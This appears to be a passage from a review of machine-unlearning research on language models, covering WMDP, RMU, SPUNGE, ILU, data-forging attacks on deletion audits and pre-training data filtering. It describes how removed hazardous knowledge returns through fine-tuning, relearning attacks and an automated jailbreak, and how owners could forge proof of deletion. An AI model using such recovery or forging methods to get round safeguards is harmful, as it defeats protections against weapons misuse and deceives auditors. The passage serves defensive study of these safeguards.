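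The group tested WAGLE on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with about seven billion weights, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In the table, forget quality is one minus the model's accuracy on those questions, so a higher score means more forgetting. General knowledge is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test. "Gradient difference" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

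| Version | Forget quality | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.461 | 0.582 |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 0.656 | 0.446 |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE | 0.687 | 0.553 |
| NPO, all weights | 0.687 | 0.375 |
| NPO with WAGLE | 0.703 | 0.503 |

WAGLE slightly improves forgetting and prevents much of the damage to the model's other abilities. With NPO, forget quality rises by less than 0.02 and general knowledge by almost 0.13. The benefit is smaller on TOFU, where gradient difference preserved abilities about equally well with or without WAGLE. Scoring the weights takes only about 4 minutes for a half-hour unlearning run on TOFU.

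WAGLE worked best when it selected between 80% and 95% of the weights, so it is better described as sparing a minority of weights than as locating where a model stores its knowledge. The choice of that minority matters. In the TOFU test with NPO, the average score for preserved abilities was 0.62 with WAGLE, 0.56 when NPO updated every weight and 0.42 when the group chose the weights at random. The method also needs tuning. The group set γ to one millionth for TOFU and WMDP but to a million for removing toxic language, so one term of the score WAGLE uses to select weights probably dominates in each case.

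Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested localization more directly in *LACUNA* by controlling where the knowledge was stored. They trained models of one and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, split the people into six groups, and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They could then check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. Leading methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly missed the weights that held the details, and attacks brought the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple gradient method erased the details and withstood the attacks.

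This supports the 2024 review's case for localization, but the successful method relied on knowing where the knowledge was stored, which no developer of an ordinary model knows. Real knowledge may also be less separated than knowledge that researchers have planted in separate weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that three unlearning algorithms all did better on models whose internal representations overlapped less. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the model, regardless of the method. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) applies localization to text, using only the words or word fragments most sensitive to the unwanted knowledge in the update.

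### Privacy, copyright and orders to destroy a model

The review's main legal example is algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator orders a company to destroy a model trained on data obtained without legal consent. The US Federal Trade Commission did this to WW International, whose weight-loss app relied on a model containing children's health information. Liu and colleagues call unlearning a viable alternative because the company could remove the effect of the illegal data and keep the rest of the model. They suggest similar uses for copyrighted text and for people who exercise a legal right to have their data erased.

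The evidence on suppressed knowledge makes "viable" seem optimistic. A regulator who accepts unlearning in place of destruction needs to know that the influence is gone, and current tests have the most trouble showing this. The review acknowledges an additional problem for copyright holders. A model may produce a passage of Harry Potter because it trained on the novel or on fans' discussions, or because it retrieved the passage from a search engine.

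Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, go further and describe "fundamental mismatches" between unlearning methods and people's broader aims for them. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote both papers, so the two groups are not simply opposed. Baracaldo has stayed involved in the legal discussion. The programme for IAPP's *Learning About Unlearning* (2026), an October privacy conference session, lists her as a speaker on deletion rights, copyright and disgorgement.

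The review also proposes an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card", a document recording who took part in an unlearning exercise, what data they meant to remove, how they did it and how the model performed in tests. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar profile, which reports the evidence for removal along six dimensions instead of combining it into one score. Either would make it easier to examine a claim that data has been removed, but an outsider would still have to trust whoever filled it in.

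### Checking a claim of deletion

An owner could offer stronger proof by recording the model's weights before and after every training step, along with the batch of examples used. An outside verifier could then repeat the steps and check that the weights match. If none of the batches contain a person's data, the record shows that the owner trained the model without it, as exact unlearning requires.

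Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a model owner might cheat by claiming to have deleted a person's data without retraining anything. In this attack, called data forging, the owner replaces each batch that contains the person's data with another that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. To find a replacement, the owner assembles many batches from the remaining data and keeps the closest match.

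In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024), Baracaldo and four colleagues examined whether a verifier would notice a forged training record. Even an honest record never matches the verifier's recalculation perfectly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. They compared these honest errors with the errors from forging. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times larger at a coarser third level. Replacing one example in a large batch sometimes left an error close to the honest range. But the forger must replace that example every time it appears in training, and the attack was too unreliable to do that.

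The verifier still has to decide how much error to allow. Suppose a verifier with one type of processor sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ from honest owners and sets the limit there. An honest owner who trained the model on another type could produce errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail the check. Raising the limit would let that owner pass but would also allow forgers larger errors.

A perfect forgery would defeat any limit. Suliman and colleagues proved that such a forgery is impossible in a standard kind of network when each batch holds a single example. For larger batches, infinitely many alternative batches can produce exactly the same change, but they knew of no efficient way to find one made of valid data, such as images whose pixel values fall within the permitted range, and conjectured that the search is computationally infeasible.

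Their largest model had only 5.7 million weights, and they concede that repeating every training step may be impossible for a large language model. The check also applies only to exact unlearning. An owner who used NPO never trained the model without the data, so there is no record of such training to check.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the group's scepticism with a proof that, under certain assumptions, randomly chosen data will almost never work as a forgery, though the proof does not rule out data engineered for the purpose. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and adds defences against two known forging attacks.

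For approximate methods, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider compare the original and updated models. The probability of the old answers should fall sharply for the data a user wanted removed and hardly change for the rest. The researchers judged eleven methods on this comparison, forgetting, preserved abilities and resistance to membership attacks, and none passed all four tests. NPO failed on preserved abilities. Gradient ascent partly passed the test of resistance to membership attacks and failed the other three.

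Their remedy improved the average scores on all four, but it would probably not meet the standard set in *Rethinking*. The original model still drafts every answer, and the system uses the updated model to reject drafts that contain the unwanted material. The user's data therefore still influences a model that the provider is running.

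## Can unlearning remove hazardous knowledge from a language model?

Baracaldo sees unlearning as a repair that developers can make after training, alongside their other defences. In IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, published by September 2024, she said developers can keep filtering their data and also "patch" a model when something goes wrong. She also said the methods are "still in their infancy" and "don't yet scale well".

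She was a guest on an IBM podcast episode from the same period, *OpenAI o1 preview, Agentforce, AI in fantasy football, and machine unlearning*. Since the IBM article, she has published on the subject mostly in joint papers.

The article reports that her team used unlearning to lower a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without affecting its accuracy on other tasks. It doesn't name the method or the test. *Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), on which Baracaldo is the fourth of five authors, describes a separate experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b on toxic text, recorded how the weights changed, and subtracted those changes from the original model. The share of toxic completions fell from 15.95% to 4.26%.

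In preliminary tests, the same subtraction could not remove hazardous knowledge without damaging the model's general performance. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biosecurity or cybersecurity. Reducing toxicity is probably easier because a model can stop writing insults without losing any facts.

### The WMDP benchmark

A public test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, so the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) each cover a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge instead. The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

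The test assumes that a model that loses the nearby knowledge also loses the dangerous kind. The group checked this with 122 biosecurity questions it had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B was about as accurate on these as on the public biosecurity questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the assumption for biosecurity, but the check did not cover the other two subjects.

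The forget set consists of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub on topics related to the test questions, but it does not include the questions themselves. A method therefore has to remove a whole area of knowledge from a limited sample. The group did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

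Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan. A low score is also limited evidence of safety, because a model that picks the wrong letter may still give the fact in a written answer.

Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method in two more ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activations, but the classifiers could not recover the removed knowledge. They also tried an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. The jailbreak worked on the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tried the jailbreak on only one question from each of two subjects.

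### How RMU works

The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces inside the model. Training minimises

average of ‖f(t) − c·u‖² over forget text + α × average of ‖f(t) − f₀(t)‖² over retain text

where f(t) is the list of activations for a word or word fragment t at one layer, and f₀(t) is what the original model produced there. The vector u points in a random direction and has length 1, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much the retain text counts. The forget loss on the left draws activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target. The retain loss on the right keeps activations for ordinary text where they were.

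Suppose a layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, so the target is (3, 4). If a hazardous passage originally produces (−2, 1), its forget loss is 25 + 9 = 34. One update moves that passage to (2, 4), for a forget loss of 1, and shifts a harmless sentence from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), for a retain loss of 0.25. With α at 10, the total loss falls from 34 to 3.5. A cruder update might move the hazardous passage exactly to the target but shift the harmless sentence to (3, 3). The total loss would then be 50, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

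RMU removes knowledge from only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". An earlier version also removed harmless knowledge. Scores held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

### Splitting the task

RMU alternates between biosecurity and cybersecurity text while it updates a single model. Kadhe and colleagues suspected that separating the subjects would work better. Their framework, SPUNGE (short for "split, unlearn, then merge"), has three steps:

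1. Split the forget set by some attribute, here the scientific field.
2. Run an unlearning method on each part separately, starting each time from the original model.
3. Merge the resulting models into one.

The merging method first discards each model's smallest weight changes. Where the remaining changes to a weight go in opposite directions, it keeps one direction and averages only the changes in that direction. If biosecurity unlearning raised a weight by 0.30 and cybersecurity unlearning lowered it by 0.10, the merged model would keep the full 0.30 increase. A plain average would shrink the increase to 0.10 and undo much of the biosecurity unlearning.

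Kadhe and colleagues tested SPUNGE with RMU on Zephyr-7B-beta. The table gives accuracy, so lower is better in the first two columns.

| Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.55% | 43.63% | 58.15% |
| RMU | 31.26% | 27.62% | 56.48% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 27.57% | 26.47% | 55.83% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If a model can answer a share k of four-choice questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough calculation, the share of biosecurity questions Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from 51% before unlearning to 8% after RMU and 3% after SPUNGE. RMU therefore removed most of the biosecurity knowledge. SPUNGE removed much of the remainder but lowered the general knowledge score by 0.65 percentage points.

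The group could not get satisfactory results from RMU on Llama2-7b because they found RMU's settings hard to tune. Llama2-7b is about the same size as Zephyr, so the methods were immature even before anyone tried to scale them up.

### Further training can bring the knowledge back

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to unlearning when a company later fine-tunes the model. They presented their paper, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, at the machine learning conference ICML. Baracaldo is the eighth of its nine authors.

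They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on six tasks unrelated to weapons, including school mathematics, news classification and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Much of the biosecurity knowledge came back. Their remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the usual unlearning objective:

minimise ℓ_u(θ) + λ × ‖∇_w ℓ(w∘θ; D)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here ℓ_u is the combined forget and retain loss, D is a dataset for an unrelated task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies the model's output and stays at 1, but the gradient measures whether changing w would improve the model's performance on D.

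A simple model with squared error as its loss shows the effect. If the model predicts 2 and the right answer is 3, the loss is (2w − 3)². Its slope at w = 1 is −4, which gives a penalty of 16λ. If the model predicts 3, the slope and the penalty are both zero. The aim is to leave the unlearned model at a point where training on D would change its weights less.

The next table shows forget quality for biosecurity, where pure guessing would score 0.75. The middle column averages results from early, midway and final checkpoints across all six tasks. The last column shows results after the group retrained the model on a small sample of the removed material. SAM is a rival method designed to make forgetting survive small changes to the weights.

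| Version | Before further training | During unrelated fine-tuning | After retraining on removed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | – | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

RMU raised forget quality by 0.32, but during unrelated fine-tuning the model averaged only 0.05 above the original, about a sixth of the gain. With ILU, the model stayed 0.28 above the original, keeping about seven-eighths of the gain. Without ILU, fine-tuning also reversed the ranking of the two older methods. RMU scored higher than NPO at first but lower afterward, so a developer who tested only before fine-tuning would have chosen the less durable method.

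ILU barely reduced accuracy on the six new tasks, which averaged 82.32% with ILU and 82.43% without it. Wang and colleagues used only the mathematics dataset for the penalty, but it also protected the model when it was trained on the other five tasks. Using three datasets gave no further benefit, perhaps because training then had several conflicting objectives.

They explain the result by comparing the directions in which unlearning and fine-tuning changed the weights. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two changes, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. After ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights in a nearly unrelated direction. This explanation is only partial, because another of their measurements fits it less well. They treat movement towards the ordinary fine-tuning direction as a sign of lost unlearning, but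 the cosine with that direction was higher for ILU (0.36) than for NPO (0.16).

ILU is weaker against someone trying to recover the removed knowledge. Retraining on a small sample of the removed material lowered plain RMU's score to 0.36, the same as the original model's. It lowered ILU's score to 0.54 and SAM's to 0.60. Wang and colleagues point out that SAM's designers had this kind of attack in mind, whereas ILU trains only on unrelated tasks. That is a fair explanation of SAM's lead, but a developer worried about deliberate misuse would still have reason to prefer SAM.

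The group also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ILU and a method called TAR both averaged 0.70 during fine-tuning, compared with 0.61 for plain NPO. Training took 15 minutes for NPO, about two hours for ILU and about five days for TAR. NPO was much more durable on this model than RMU had been on Zephyr, so durability depends on the model and method as well as on the later training.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) similarly report, in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, that a model can pass standard tests and still reveal knowledge it was meant to forget. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal", but that real removal is possible. One suggestion is to train the model on documents with false information about the dangerous topic, so that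 wrong facts replace the right ones.

### Would complete removal be enough?

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper on the mismatch between unlearning and its aims, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and their co-authors doubt that even successful removal would make a model safe. A model may combine the facts it still has to work out something its developer removed. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt. The harm in an answer depends partly on what the user does with it, which the developer cannot control by changing the model's weights.

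The best reply is to expect less from unlearning. Li and colleagues describe it as one part of a larger set of safeguards, and Baracaldo assumes in her remark about patching that the other defences stay in place. A model with no specialist knowledge is still less useful to a novice, even if an expert could supply what is missing.

Cooper's objection probably becomes stronger as models improve, because a model that reasons well can reconstruct more from the knowledge that remains. Zephyr and Llama-3-8B are too weak to test this. Even Yi-34B, on which Li and colleagues tried their jailbreak, is a 2023 model. Good results on these models therefore don't show that unlearning would work on a current frontier system.

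The side effects are also harder to judge in larger models. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes experiments that sorted facts by how often the relevant names appeared together in the training data of Olmo-7B, an openly documented model. Frequent facts were harder to erase, and as models grew, evaluation methods could give conflicting results about the side effects. Specialised weapons knowledge is presumably rare in web text, which should make it easier to erase, but the ordinary biology it builds on is common.

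In 2025, Fazl Barez and other researchers raised a different objection, that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it also has beneficial uses. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker, and a network defender has to understand how intruders get in. In Wang and colleagues' summary, existing algorithms struggle when safety and usefulness conflict in this way. The damage Li and colleagues found in virology and computer security is an example.

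Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original through a controlled service. They also filled WMDP mainly with offensive knowledge, to avoid removing what defenders need. The controlled service would work well for large institutions with known staff but is less helpful to a student or an independent security researcher, and the provider still has to verify customers' identities and intentions.

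A provider that keeps its weights private can also address the fine-tuning problem by running unlearning last, after a customer has adapted the model, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot do this. Li and colleagues say that their approach does not address people relearning hazardous knowledge with open models. ILU and SAM matter most for these models.

### Filtering the data before training

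Developers can also remove hazardous documents before a model learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and other researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. The models knew little about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about these threats, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training.

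Filtering resembles exact unlearning done in advance. The model never learns from the documents the filter catches, so they leave no hidden influence to bring back. Li and colleagues warned that attackers could reintroduce filtered information by fine-tuning, but the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that this takes far more effort than recovering knowledge from an unlearned model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so this part of Cooper's objection applies to filtering too.

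The main disadvantage of filtering is that a developer has to decide what is dangerous before training begins. The filter will also miss some documents, and according to IBM, retraining a large model to remove unwanted data takes months and costs millions of dollars. A company that builds on somebody else's model usually has no control over the training data. In these cases unlearning is still useful as the patch that Baracaldo described. Filtering may make unlearning more effective, because whatever the filter misses will appear less often in the training data, and in the Olmo experiments, rarer facts were easier to erase.
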